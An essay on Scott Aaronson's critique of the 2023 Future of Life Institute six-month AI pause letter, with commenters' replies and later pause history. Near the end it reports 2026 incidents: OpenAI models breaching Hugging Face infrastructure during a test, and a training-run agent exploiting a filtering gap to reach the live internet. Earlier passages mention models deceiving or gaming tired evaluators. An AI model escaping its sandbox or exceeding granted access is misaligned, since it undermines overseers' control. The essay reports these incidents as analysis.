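# Scott Aaronson's critique of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month AI pause

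## The pause letter and Aaronson's position in March 2023

On 30 March 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, a blog post about an open letter that newspapers had reported on a day earlier. More than a thousand people, many of them AI researchers, had signed the letter, which asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Aaronson explained why he had not signed and asked the signatories four questions. He was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from a pause. He thought some pauses were defensible, but he objected to the reasons given for this one, especially by signatories who had spent the previous months calling the technology a fraud.

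"Scaling" means making AI models more capable by training them with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). By 2023 scaling had produced several strong large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to predict text by training on enormous quantities of writing. The best known were OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, about two weeks before Aaronson wrote. He called GPT-4's abilities spectacular because it aced Advanced Placement exams in biology and macroeconomics and could alter images by editing their source code, which nobody had programmed it to do.

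### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, published the letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "immediately" for "at least 6 months". It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every major developer. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium."

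The demand was narrower than many headlines implied. Labs could keep selling and improving their existing models, and FLI described the proposal as a step back from a race towards ever-larger models and "not a pause on AI development in general". The demand was also somewhat vague. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the signatories had defined neither a model's "power" nor the means of verification. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred to models "larger" than GPT-4 and suggested measuring the amount of computation in a training run. That is easier to measure than power, but OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor the computation used to train it, so outsiders could not have said exactly where the limit was.

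The Future of Life Institute named four dangers, each as a question. The signatories asked whether society should let machines fill its news and conversation with "propaganda and untruth", and whether it should hand every job over to them, "including the fulfilling ones". The other two questions were about nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people, and about losing control of civilisation. The first worry applied to chatbots already on sale, while the last two were about machines that nobody had yet built. The first footnote is similarly broad, citing both the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues that gave critics the term "stochastic parrot" for a language model, meaning a system that recombines text without understanding it.

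The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system built under the protocols would have to meet a demanding standard of safety. Meanwhile, developers were to work with policymakers on measures including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important for labs to seek independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now."

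Aaronson summarised all this as a moratorium to give research on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) time to catch up. In comment 14 under the post, he added that he thought the main audience was OpenAI, and perhaps Google, with governments second, and that the signatories seemed to envisage six months of research rather than lawmaking. He was right that the letter addresses AI labs first and governments second. But his summary omits the policy programme, which takes up one of the letter's longest paragraphs, so a reader who knows only the post would think the signatories had asked mainly for time to do research.

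### Who signed, and who objected

The Future of Life Institute dates the letter 22 March 2023. It had more than 1,100 signatures when Kahn reported on it a week later, and the count on the institute's page now stands at 31,810. The early signatories included Elon Musk, who had cofounded OpenAI and later fallen out with it, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and two chief executives of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The signatory most respected by researchers was probably Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Aaronson listed others he noticed, including the AI textbook author Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang,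 and Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis, two researchers who have long doubted language models. He wrote that many of them were his friends and colleagues, and that many probably agreed with each other about little else.

The letter's first critics objected for opposing reasons, and Kahn collected several of their responses that day. Andrew Ng, another deep-learning pioneer, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He said AI was already helping people in education, health care and food, and that only governments could enforce a halt, which would mean officials stopping technologies they did not understand. Bender, whose paper the signatories had cited, complained that they were feeding the hype, and said the real harms were concentrated power, reproduced oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural one. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the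 letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. A spokesperson for Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, welcomed the debate without endorsing the pause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the signatories had asked for far too little. He had been writing since the 2000s about the danger of machines smarter than people, and had done more than anyone to build a community around that worry. His TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. The halt would last until researchers had solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and he thought that might take decades. Without a solution, he expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to kill everyone.

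Yudkowsky argued that states should be prepared to bomb data centres that broke the ban, and that nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. He quoted an email from his partner about a daughter's first lost tooth, and wrote of the fear that the girl would not get to grow up. "Shut it all down," he concluded. Aaronson found the passage about the daughter moving. He took the article as seriously as the letter and responded to both.

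### Aaronson at OpenAI

Aaronson made his name in quantum computing and computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or other resources a problem takes to solve, before he turned to AI safety. He is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, where he directs the Quantum Information Center. He had written a widely read blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, since 2005. The OpenAI job came about through the blog, where readers asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that somebody could answer. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask if he was serious.

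In June 2022 Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he would start a one-year leave the following week to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He would work mostly from Texas and keep 30 per cent of his time for his students and the quantum centre. He wanted to find out what complexity theory could contribute to getting an AI to do what people want, and he had three candidate projects. The first was a theory of learning in settings where a single wrong query might be fatal. The second was to define what it means to "explain" a neural network's output, and to determine how hard such explanations are to find. The third was to work out whether a weaker agent can check the work of a stronger one. This is close to a central question in complexity theory, where recognising a correct answer often looks far easier than finding it.

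Aaronson was about nine months into his leave at OpenAI when the letter appeared. The one-year leave was later extended to two, covering the academic years 2022–2023 and 2023–2024, according to his homepage. In May 2024, he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the leave was due to end that summer and that he wanted to spend the remaining months getting watermarking into use. A watermark in ChatGPT's text would let other people determine whether someone had used the chatbot to write it. Watermarking was also on the letter's list of policies, so Aaronson was working on one of its proposed measures at OpenAI, the company it was chiefly aimed at.

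That position could make him look as if he was defending an employer, and Aaronson raised this himself before any reader did. He acknowledged that the letter was presumably aimed at OpenAI more than at anyone else, and said he would answer "strictly for myself". He also said that opinion inside the company was more varied than outsiders might expect, and that many people there had discussed slowing down or "even forcefully advocated" it. He named nobody and gave no numbers, so this is one insider's impression. When a reader called Ofer asked in comment 174 whether he owned equity in OpenAI, Aaronson replied in the next comment that he did not.

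Aaronson's answer addresses the most obvious financial motive but not his other ties to OpenAI. He liked and admired the people he worked with there, and he had signed a nondisclosure agreement covering proprietary information. One commenter, Damian, found the post's tone defensive (comment 16). Still, its arguments don't rely on inside knowledge, so a reader can test them all without trusting Aaronson's account of OpenAI.

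### "Reform" AI alignment

Four months before the letter, *Reform AI Alignment* (2022) set out Aaronson's position among people who worry about AI. Borrowing from the branches of Judaism, he called Yudkowsky's camp Orthodox and his own Reform. As he uses the terms, the Orthodox believe that superhuman AI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and they fear an AI that deceives its makers and then strikes within hours or days. Reform worriers take that possibility seriously but are at least as worried about bad people using powerful AI as a weapon. They expect a disaster to unfold slowly, with well-informed people seeing it coming and failing to stop it. They also want the general public and mainstream science on their side, and they study existing systems because researchers can use them to learn which safety ideas fail.

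Aaronson cared most about this last point. He told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experimental data to make progress, because researchers need something outside themselves to show them when they are wrong. For decades alignment had neither. Systems like GPT finally supplied data, which is a large part of why he took the job.

The contrast is Aaronson's own, and some of the people he contrasted himself with disputed how it described them. In comment 9 under Aaronson's post, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the first four of Aaronson's eight differences as lopsided but basically right and rejected the other four as unfair. Kokotajlo noted that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of a takeover unfolding over something like six months, rather than hours or days.

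A Reform worrier could support or oppose the pause. A coordinated halt seems the natural remedy if danger builds slowly and nobody can align the incentives to stop it. But if knowledge comes from working with real systems, a halt on building new ones would hamper safety research as well as business, though researchers would still have had GPT-4 to study.

### The shape of the post

Aaronson began with concessions. The idea that AI now called for extreme caution struck him as "far from absurd", and he did not rule out that advanced AI would one day need the kind of safeguards that surround nuclear weapons. There was a world not so far from this one, he wrote, in which he too would back a pause, and he named one sort of event that might tip him over. Before joining, though, he had four questions for the signatories, a number he took from the Passover ritual, with the holiday a week away:

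1. Would the same rationale have justified pausing almost any new technology, such as the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the Internet?
2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. When would anyone know that it was safe to resume scaling, and why would the precautionary principle not apply forever?
4. Were you mocking GPT as unimpressive until about last week, and if so, how can it also be an existential danger?

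The precautionary principle is the rule that an activity with unknown and possibly grave harms should wait until somebody shows it to be safe.

Aaronson then answered the questions on Yudkowsky's behalf. He rejected the Orthodox position but found it "intellectually consistent", thought its conclusions followed from its premises, and believed its holders could easily answer all four questions. He was puzzled instead by the signatories who were LLM sceptics, people who think language models are overrated and lack real understanding. Some of them had signed a warning about these models while still ridiculing both the models' abilities and predictions of an AI apocalypse.

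Aaronson then said that the story leading from the next GPT to the death of his children still had too many gaps for him to fill in. He acknowledged that he might be making "the greatest mistake of my life" and invited readers to persuade him, politely and charitably, to sign. The post drew 199 responses, including a handful of automatic links from other sites. Some commenters had signed the letter, including Jonathan Oppenheim (comment 44). By comment 36, Aaronson was thanking everyone for a far better discussion than usual.

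## Three questions about the rationale: other technologies, six months, and when to resume

### Would the same reasoning have stopped the printing press?

Aaronson suspected that the signatories' reasoning would also have justified pausing earlier technologies. He paraphrased it roughly as saying that nobody yet knows what AI will do and terrible people will very probably misuse it, so the responsible course is to wait until everyone is confident that they won't. He said he would be less confused by the sceptical signatories if they openly accepted this consequence and argued that governments should have slowed down printing presses to avert Europe's religious wars, radio transmitters to prevent the rise of Hitler, and home Internet to prevent the election of Donald Trump. They would also have to trust those governments to foresee the harms and manage the pauses.

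Aaronson answered on behalf of the Orthodox that AI differs from every earlier technology because it could become to people what people are to orangutans. A commenter, Nick K, objected that people treat orangutans quite kindly. Aaronson replied, in comment 134, that all three orangutan species are critically endangered and still exist only because some humans have tried to stop other humans from wiping them out. So he did not object to the comparison itself, but he doubted that anyone had shown how the next GPT would put people in the orangutans' place.

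John Baez pointed out in comment 115 that the signatories had not predicted anything as dire as the death of all carbon-based life. In comment 118, he added that most of them probably feared much less extreme things, and that Aaronson seemed to be using Yudkowsky as "a straw man".

Aaronson's reply in comment 126 is the clearest version of his argument. If the worries about language models resemble those about printing, radio or the Internet, for instance that bad people will spread misinformation, then an enforced pause "might or might not be a good idea", and people should weigh it as they would have weighed a pause on those inventions. It is hard to see the pause as a desperate necessity unless somebody shows a reasonable chance that a near-future system such as GPT-5 could permanently disempower humanity, and Aaronson thought that this case rested on Yudkowsky's assumptions. That reasonably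 explains why he brought up Yudkowsky. But it also leaves the signatories to choose between ordinary harms that don't clearly call for a pause and extinction-level harms that only the Orthodox have argued for, when many possible harms fall between the two.

Some commenters thought the harms were ordinary but still wanted a pause, or something like it. Alexis Hunt wrote in comment 5 that the logic applied to any technology, and that there was a case for pausing until regulators had prepared for the problems they could already foresee. Sabine, in comment 116, compared AI with social media, whose owners made money from sloppy designs that spread misinformation and invaded privacy while lawmakers lagged behind. Sabine expected AI to be "a factor 100 or so worse" and wanted product checks like those for new drugs. This argument is coherent and close to the one Aaronson had asked for, but it is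 mostly an argument for regulating products. Hunt called scaling "not a coherent regulatory concern", and it isn't obvious why OpenAI would have to stop training GPT-5 while officials wrote rules about copyright and hiring software.

In comment 16, Damian answered with an alternative history of radio. An inventor builds a set with one vacuum tube, and it plays music. A month later, a set with ten tubes picks up signals from anywhere on Earth, and nobody fully understands why. With a hundred tubes, it transcribes the thoughts of mammals. With a thousand, it transcribes everyone's thoughts and detects something huge in space, which the inventor now proposes to contact. Damian would have paused that radio for four reasons: it improves at a nonlinear rate, there is no obvious barrier to much greater performance, its makers don't really understand it, and they can't control even the current version.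 The story is loaded, since a radio that reads minds is much more alarming than a chatbot that passes biology exams. But the four reasons fit the language models of 2023 fairly well, and they don't depend on assuming misuse or extinction.

Aaronson himself also worried about a danger far worse than propaganda that people can fear without accepting Yudkowsky's premises. In comment 108 he gave the example of an AI that tells a user how to make "a new super-COVID". He expected AIs that help bad people kill others to become a risk well before AIs that form such intentions themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) cites a similar example from 2022, when researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could design new biochemical weapons. This example supports the worry better than it supports the pause, because a halt on training systems larger than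 GPT-4 would presumably not have affected a specialised drug-design model.

Gabriele, who had signed the letter, compared AI to nuclear physics and genetic engineering rather than to radios and aeroplanes, and would "definitely" have advised a moratorium on the first two (comment 92). Genetic engineering did have one, which began in 1974 according to another commenter, Mr_Squiggle, who says the restrictions relaxed after scientists did the safety work and set up guidelines (comment 150). The Future of Life Institute, which cites the same episode, says scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) because of potential hazards. It says that at the 1975 Asilomar conference they prohibited certain experiments and designed rules for doing the rest safely, and that huge progress in biotechnology followed.

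If that account is right, the biologists stopped because they were unsure and started again when they had rules. They neither treated their technology like the printing press nor believed that it would probably kill everyone. This is the best answer to Aaronson's first question, although pausing is easier for scientists suspending their own experiments than for companies with customers and rivals. In a footnote, the Future of Life Institute also lists human cloning, human germline modification (genetic changes that children inherit), gain-of-function research (which gives pathogens new abilities) and eugenics. These are odder precedents for a six-month pause, since human cloning, for example, was not stopped temporarily so that it could resume more safely.

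Aaronson's question remains a problem for signatories who feared only propaganda or lost jobs. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made the related complaint that the signatories had conflated worries about jobs and untruth with worries about human extinction, which call for very different remedies. He was confident that they had done so deliberately. A pause in training was the only readily available step that could lay the groundwork for addressing either set of worries.

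### Why six months?

When Aaronson asked why the pause should last six months, he left out that the signatories had asked for "at least" six months. He wrote that the number had deeply confused him until a friend in academic AI, who had long been sceptical about doom, explained why he had signed. The friend and his colleagues had started writing papers about ChatGPT's safety problems, but a few months later OpenAI released GPT-4 and made the work obsolete. They were now writing about GPT-4 and wondering whether GPT-5 would make that work obsolete too. Aaronson concluded that six months might not save civilisation but was just enough for "getting papers into academic AI conferences."

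The joke is good but slightly unfair, because if researchers can't finish studying one model before the next replaces it, the public never gets a finished study of the model it is using. Damian took the joke as an accusation about the critics' real motives, and replied in comment 16 that someone who worked on safety at OpenAI was better placed than the public to say how long it would take to be confident in these systems.

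Hardly anyone in the thread defended six months as the right number. Aaronson described the Orthodox position as being that six months was far too short but better than nothing. Damian called it a "random, human-sized compromise". Gabriele said you could ask the same question about any length of time, and that six is more than zero. Hunt preferred 18 months, as long enough for a government to produce a proper response and short enough to force it to. Chris Leong (comment 21) thought six months might be short enough to be politically feasible and long enough for people to step back and talk.

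In comment 26 Damian gave a more interesting defence of the six months, arguing that the labs should pause mainly to practise pausing rather than to do research, because nobody should test a sprinkler system for the first time in a burning building. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a signatory, developed the idea in comment 76. Liokumovich wrote that six months was too short for significant progress on alignment but might be enough for a breakthrough in "AI labs' alignment", meaning proof that the leading companies could stop together when they had strong financial reasons not to. The companies could use the time to agree on independent overseers and to lobby for laws and treaties. Liokumovich thought this might be the only chance, because OpenAI was ahead of everyone else and seemed more conscientious than many.

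Mowshowitz also valued the pause almost entirely as a precedent. He expected it to have very little effect on the pace of progress, because labs could still gather data, refine existing models and build products on top of GPT-4, and a GPT-5 trained six months later would be a better GPT-5. He therefore had little patience with claims that a pause would do terrible damage. He also thought training was the right stage to control, because a large training run is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment, whereas a small rogue group can build on a model already released.

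These two defences partly conflict. Liokumovich wanted the companies to show that they could give up something valuable, while Mowshowitz reassured critics that the companies would give up hardly anything. A pause that requires little sacrifice is easier to get, but it gives less evidence of whether the same companies would accept one that requires a lot.

Jonathan Oppenheim signed because he wanted democratic oversight of AI, a reason that didn't depend on the pause lasting six months. In comment 44 he admitted that he wouldn't have chosen a six-month moratorium himself, but he was unwilling to wait for a perfect set of demands. He compared signing to voting for a candidate one only partly agrees with, and called it "a tactical decision". Mark Gubrud signed while expecting no moratorium to happen (comment 66). Signing on these terms is coherent, but it doesn't answer Aaronson's question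 about the pause itself.

Other commenters thought such a pause would backfire. CB, in comment 2, said that a moratorium in the United States would give China a six-month head start. Henry Kautz predicted in comment 7 that a pause would not stay limited to six months or to language models, and that American and European AI research would lose its funding for years. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" That is plausible for a pause of exactly six months, but much less reassuring for one of "at least" six months with no fixed end.

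In comment 71, Eric S. Raymond objected that groups would cheat. Each group that wants power can join a moratorium, refuse openly, or claim to have joined and continue in secret. Those who continue in secret gain on everyone honest, so Raymond expected a covert arms race that would leave the most powerful AI with the most paranoid groups. He wanted developers to open their code and training data instead. Mowshowitz's point about equipment partly answers the objection, since a very large training run is hard to hide. The signatories had asked for a verifiable pause but hadn't explained how anyone would verify it.

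Boaz Barak suggested restricting the deployment of existing models before restricting the development of new ones (comment 45). He argued that existing models could already do harm and that restrictions on deployment would be much easier to verify. They would also slow training, because a company that can't sell a model has less reason to build it. This seems a better remedy for harms like fraud or misinformation than the pause the signatories called for. But it does nothing about a model that is dangerous while it is still inside the lab, a problem that was no longer hypothetical three years later.

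### When could scaling resume?

Aaronson asked when anyone would know that scaling was safe, or at least that pausing had become riskier than scaling. Without some answer, the precautionary principle would apply forever. The Orthodox answer, in Aaronson's words, is that people can resume when, and only when, they understand their AIs so deeply that they "can mathematically explain why they won't do anything bad". That condition is clear, though nobody may ever meet it. A commenter called M2 accepted that the principle might apply forever, since human life had been OK without AI (comment 173).

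The signatories did state conditions, which Aaronson's post doesn't discuss. In the Future of Life Institute's letter, they wrote that labs should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. They also wanted the new protocols to ensure that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That phrase comes from criminal law, where it is the highest standard of proof. Yet the footnote defending it cites an OECD principle under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk", a much lower bar. Most drivers consider the risk of a fatal crash reasonable, but few would call driving safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A lab trying to comply could not have known which standard to meet.

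The signatories also didn't explain what should happen if the protocols weren't ready after six months. The Future of Life Institute said its "central hope" for that period was for the racing companies to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It conceded that its wider proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and said the pause could help channel the political will for them. These reasons for starting a pause don't establish when to end it, so Aaronson's third question holds up well against the letter as written.

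Mowshowitz shared this worry, although he was glad that the letter existed. He thought its burden of proof was close to a de facto ban, because no one could ever be confident that a new technology's widespread effects would be positive. He wanted people who favoured a ban to say so. His own version would let labs develop a powerful system once they were "certain that the new system can be contained" and that it posed no existential risk, and would require public risk assessments before deployment. This drops the requirement that AI be good for society, but certainty is a higher standard than confidence, and it is hard to see how a lab would reach it.

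Damian gave a better answer in comment 16. He would settle for a pause until researchers could build "a fire alarm that detects this kind of fire" or reliably predict what a model was going to do. After that, people could haggle over how much risk to bear; he called zero risk impossible and absurd. Researchers could meet his condition by finding a way to measure the danger, without proving that there is none, so the pause need not last forever. Liokumovich thought humanity could wait 10 or 20 years, but would find scaling more acceptable once there was an independent committee overseeing the labs, a way for the labs to cooperate, and a narrow ban on the most dangerous models.

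The leading labs never agreed to the joint pause. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed what had happened instead: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress, and emergency meetings at the White House. This somewhat supports Oppenheim's tactics, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 would surely have caught politicians' attention without a letter.

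In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people. The prohibition would have no fixed length and would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that this was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

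The second appeal avoids two of Aaronson's questions almost entirely. It sets no six-month term, and a ban on superintelligence plainly doesn't extend to other technologies such as the printing press. It also answers the third question, when to resume, more directly than the 2023 letter did, since it names what would have to change. But it doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or how to measure public support. The ban could well last forever, though that is much less awkward for people who asked for a prohibition than for people who claim to want a short pause.

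OpenAI's own pauses in 2026 had narrower conditions. The first followed an internal test in which several of its models breached the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level on its scale of cybersecurity risk. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want. The pause covered its latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to secure the research environments, attack them in tests and extend monitoring. They had also suspended other work straight after the breach, and reviewed it one workload at a time to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning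 run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment".

OpenAI paused again a month later. On 20 September an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network filtering and reached a public chatbot service, although it was supposed to have no access to the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

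The length of the 11-day pause depended on the repair, and engineers can check whether a gap in a filter is closed. OpenAI could use that test because it knew what had gone wrong, whereas the signatories of 2023 were mostly worried about dangers that nobody had found yet. For the largest training run, where the concern was more general, OpenAI's condition was about as vague as theirs, because OpenAI didn't say how much evidence of alignment would be enough. OpenAI also set its own conditions and decided when it had met them, while the signatories had wanted independent experts to audit the rules.

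Both incidents happened before release, during testing or training, so Barak's restrictions on deployment would not have prevented either. The incidents are good evidence for controlling training as well. The evidence on cooperation is more mixed. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. By 2 September, Anthropic had paused some training too. So companies can pause training even while they are racing each other and reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. But each company stopped separately, and Fortune described them as apparently competing to look the most attuned to safety. Their pauses fell short of the joint, verifiable pause that Liokumovich had hoped would set a precedent.

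The frontier companies had by then signed a joint letter about "pacing", and Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established", the kind of standards that the open letter's signatories had wanted the labs to write during a six-month pause in 2023.

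## Can a language model be both unimpressive and dangerous?

The fourth question was the sharpest of the four, because it accused some signatories of contradicting themselves. Aaronson asked whether they had been ridiculing GPT until about a week earlier as "a stochastic parrot, lacking common sense, piffle, a scam", only to turn round and declare that it could be an existential danger. "How can you have it both ways?" he wrote. The argument behind the question goes roughly like this:

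1. Some signatories think GPT-4 is unimpressive and often say so.
2. The same people have signed a letter that treats more powerful versions of it as a grave danger.
3. If GPT-4 is dangerous, that is because it is either too stupid or too smart.
4. If it is too stupid, GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, so companies should scale as fast as they can "for safety reasons".
5. If it is too smart, the sceptics should say so and stop ridiculing it.

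The Orthodox avoid the problem at the first step. They are terrified of GPT-4 because they think it is extremely impressive. An LLM sceptic has to avoid the problem at step 3 or step 4.

In comment 39 Aaronson granted that there were "logically conceivable ways" to consider GPT both unimpressive and dangerous, but he found them strained. People feared that GPT would persuade humans to let it run critical infrastructure, write propaganda that swings elections, or design a virus, and he pointed out that all of these would be pretty impressive. He suspected that the sceptics hated what GPT's success did to their view of the world and were trying any argument against it that might catch on. His own argument doesn't depend on this guess about their motives.

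### Would a smarter model be safer?

Step 4 alarmed readers who thought it was Aaronson's own opinion. OneAdam12 (comment 69) was scared to hear an expert imply that alignment would solve itself as models grew. Tim Chirananthavat (comment 135) expected larger models to be harder to control, because a better model might learn to seem correct to a tired evaluator rather than be correct.

Aaronson told both of them that he held no such general view. He wrote in comment 137 that a smarter model could be better at following safety instructions but also better at deception. He had meant the inference only for people who already believed that the danger came from stupidity, and in comment 72 he added the condition "all else being equal."

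People will probably rely more on a model that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose GPT-5 makes mistakes half as often as GPT-4, and people use it for ten times as many decisions. They would then act on five times as many mistakes, even though each answer is safer. A commenter called fred made a similar point in comment 80 under Aaronson's post, saying that a fool matters far more once somebody gives him the keys to the White House. He also mentioned log4j and OpenSSL, two free software libraries whose flaws caused trouble across the industry because so many products contained them. Somebody who thinks stupidity is the entire problem can therefore reasonably object to putting a slightly less stupid model in front of many more people, but will find it harder to explain why a company shouldn't train one.

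### The missing third belief

A commenter called Hans Holander was the most persistent sceptic in the thread. Holander posted links about GPT-4 failing at coding problems that weren't in its training data, and about ChatGPT inventing scientific references. In comment 177, Holander concluded that language models really are stochastic parrots, which impress people only because they have so much training data and so many parameters.

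Aaronson replied in the next comment that if language models are parrots that scaling can't improve, there was no reason whatsoever to pause. Such models would never form plans to take over the world, or help evil people form them. He argued that everyone would soon notice that the models didn't solve their problems, and that a six-month pause would only delay "this much-needed reckoning." On 1 April he reused the reply to open a new post, *Quips are what I've got*, in which he also admitted that he had no settled worldview.

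The first commenter there, Some 1, objected that people have always spent resources on things that don't work, such as rain dances and Ponzi schemes. Aaronson answered in comment 3 with a more careful version of the charge. He argued that someone who believes both that language models produce only rubbish and that governments must urgently regulate or ban them seems to need a third, unstated belief that "most people are complete morons", who will fall for a scam the sceptic can see through and who need the government to protect them from themselves.

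This improves on the original question because it treats the two beliefs as consistent and focuses on what else a sceptic must think. But the third belief is a caricature. Tim McCormack pointed out in comment 6 that fake articles were already polluting search results and that scammers were using AI to imitate voices. People don't have to be morons to be harmed by either. Aaronson didn't dispute the harm. He replied that his central problem that year was how to tell bots from humans, and that a good solution could greatly reduce scams and misinformation.

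Peter had given a better counterexample in comment 133 under Aaronson's earlier post. He had asked ChatGPT about the cycle double cover conjecture in mathematics. ChatGPT correctly said that the conjecture was unsolved, but then cited a nonexistent paper on a special case, attributed to two real mathematicians and using a method in which both are experts. Peter worried about Wikipedia, which survives malicious edits because volunteers can spot nonsense much more easily than vandals can write it. With a chatbot, a few pranksters could produce more plausible nonsense than the volunteers could check, and even an expert might have to look up the references to recognise it. A sceptic therefore needs a much milder third belief, that people can't check everything they read, which hardly anyone would deny.

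A commenter called De Morgan tried to turn the charge back on Aaronson (comment 7), saying it was just as hard to believe that chatbots are a "galactic leap" and also benign, which he took to be Aaronson's position. Aaronson answered that he thought they were either a galactic leap or relatively benign, and told the commenter to "apply your namesake law". Under De Morgan's law, "not both A and B" is equivalent to "either not A or not B". Denying that a model is both unimpressive and dangerous therefore means saying that it is either impressive or not dangerous. A model could still be impressive and dangerous, as Yudkowsky thinks, or impressive and benign. Only the combination that the sceptics defended is excluded, so the dispute is over whether anything can be unimpressive and dangerous at once.

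### Unreliable machines that people trust

In comment 20, Holander gave the example of an unreliable aeroplane that regulators approve for mass travel. Such an aeroplane is dangerous because it flies well enough to attract passengers but sometimes crashes, whereas one that never left the ground would be harmless. The example is a good answer for anyone who thinks language models are useful but unreliable, but it doesn't help someone who thinks they are a worthless scam, because a machine has to work fairly well before people trust it enough to get hurt.

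Holander also quoted figures from a post by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles, and later found errors in 41 of them. Kapoor and Narayanan thought CNET's editors, who were presumably intelligent, had missed the errors because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems.

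Holander's grimmest example was a Belgian man who killed himself after talking with a chatbot for weeks, and whose widow blamed the chatbot. A commenter on Aaronson's post, fred, pointed out that the man had used a lesser model than ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to make it stable. One case can't establish what the chatbot contributed. If it did contribute, a mediocre model was enough to do terrible harm, but a better one might have been safer, as Aaronson's conditional would predict.

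In comment 16, Damian answered with an analogy about a home-made gun. An inventor who says he is building a gun points a stick with a little pillow on it at Damian, who calls it "a piffle, a scam". The inventor returns with some fireworks strapped to the stick, and then with a thousand. It is still a bad gun, but what he is doing is now very dangerous. The analogy addresses step 4 as well as step 3, because each version is more powerful than the last without being a better gun. A sceptic can say the same about scaling, but only by admitting that it adds some kind of power. Damian was not such a sceptic himself. GPT-3 had stunned him, and he was quite willing to say that GPT-4 might be too smart.

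Gary Marcus, the signatory whose scepticism Aaronson mentioned most, had already answered this question when Aaronson asked it. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written while the letter was still under embargo, Marcus said he still thought language models had little to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the broad abilities of a person. In the near term, he worried about "Mediocre AI that is unreliable" but that huge numbers of people use and companies connect to everything else. Adept.AI, for example, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. Marcus argued that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", which often comes down to access, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. A reader of a later Marcus essay added a real example, the Morris worm of 1988, a piece of "second rate code"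 that damaged many computers on the early Internet.

This refutes the charge when the danger is fraud or everyday errors. Europol, the EU's police agency, had just warned that criminals could use language models to write more convincing phishing messages, faster and in greater numbers, which requires only fluency. The essay is weaker on catastrophes. Marcus suggested that terrorists using language models might bring about a nuclear war or spread pathogens worse than Covid-19, but admitted that nobody had any idea how likely this was. A model that gave real help with a pathogen would be impressive, as Aaronson had said.

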